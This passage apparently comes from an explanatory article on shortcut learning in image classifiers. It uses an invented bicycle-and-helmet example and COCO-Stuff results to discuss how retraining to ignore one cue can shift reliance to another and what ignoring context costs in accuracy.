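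Choosing the best settings was also difficult, because with two validation pictures per group, each group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This affected RR-ClArC most, since it has many settings and its results were very sensitive to small changes in them. The study used only one type of network, ResNet-18, and each dataset had one intended cue. The ranking could be quite different with more data.

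If the cue were a cyclist's legs, someone would have to label which photographs show legs in a riding position, including those without a bicycle. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC might separate legs from a frame in the same part of the picture better than masks could, because they represent the cue as a direction in the network's features. This would work only if the network represents legs and frames differently.

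### When one shortcut replaces another

Training a model to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another, because two cues that come from the same source can substitute for each other. Suppose that in the invented collection, 80% of people in a riding position wear a helmet, whether they are on a bicycle or a horse, and nobody else does.

| | Bicycle | Something else | Odds of a bicycle |
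|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and helmet | 640 | 40 | 16 to 1 |
| Legs, no helmet | 160 | 10 | 16 to 1 |
| Neither | 200 | 950 | about 1 to 5 |

When a classifier uses the legs, the helmet adds no information, since the odds of a bicycle are 16 to 1 with or without it. If retraining stops the classifier from using the legs, the helmet becomes useful. The odds are 16 to 1 in photographs with a helmet and 360 to 960, or 3 to 8, in those without one. A rule based on the helmet alone would classify 80% of the photographs correctly but miss every parked bicycle.

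If the retrained model had switched from the legs to other parts of the rider, a tester who removed only the legs would see no change in the score and might conclude that the repair had worked. Removing the whole rider would reveal the new shortcut. GroupDRO and last-layer retraining could detect the problem if the groups were defined by whether a rider is present, but a cue such as the street would remain.

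Other cues of this kind are easy to overlook. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort celebrity faces by gender, it often grouped them by background colour instead. In the tissue samples, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Their experiments do not show whether removing the intended cue made the networks rely more on these other cues.

### What ignoring context costs

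*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of useful context: something in the air is more likely to be an aeroplane than a pig. Singla and colleagues mention matchsticks, where a bright flame can hide the match but is also good evidence that there is one.

Ignoring a cue can discard useful information. If the ideal observer from the bicycle example could not use the legs, its estimates of 97% and 30% for the half-hidden object would both become 67%.

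The two studies of COCO-Stuff measured how much performance real networks lose when they are retrained to ignore the cue. The table shows average precision in percent over the 20 biased objects, with the original study's result first and the repeat study's second.

| Training | Object alone | Object with companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 / 23.9 | 66.2 / 65.0 |
| Photographs of the pairs removed | 28.4 / 29.0 | 28.7 / 59.6 |
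| Tenfold weight for objects alone | 30.4 / 28.5 | 60.8 / 60.0 |
| Maps separated | 26.4 / 26.9 | 64.9 / 64.2 |
| Features split | 28.8 / 28.1 | 66.0 / 64.8 |

The simplest methods improved recognition of objects on their own about as much as the more elaborate ones did, but they lost at least 5 points on objects shown with their companions. Part of the loss from removing photographs may come from having less data, since this method discarded more than a third of the training set. The size of that loss also differs widely between the original and repeat studies. Splitting the features caused very little loss, probably because the network could still use the companion when there was one.

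Whether retraining is worth even a small loss in performance depends on how often the object appears alone. Splitting the features raised the score by 19.6 points on 24 skateboards without people and lowered it by 0.5 points on 1,068 with people. If these were ordinary accuracies, the retrained network would recognise about five more skateboards without people and five fewer with them. A developer whose photographs resembled COCO would see no overall benefit, but one who needed to find bicycles left in a stairwell would have far more to gain, because hardly any of them would have a rider.
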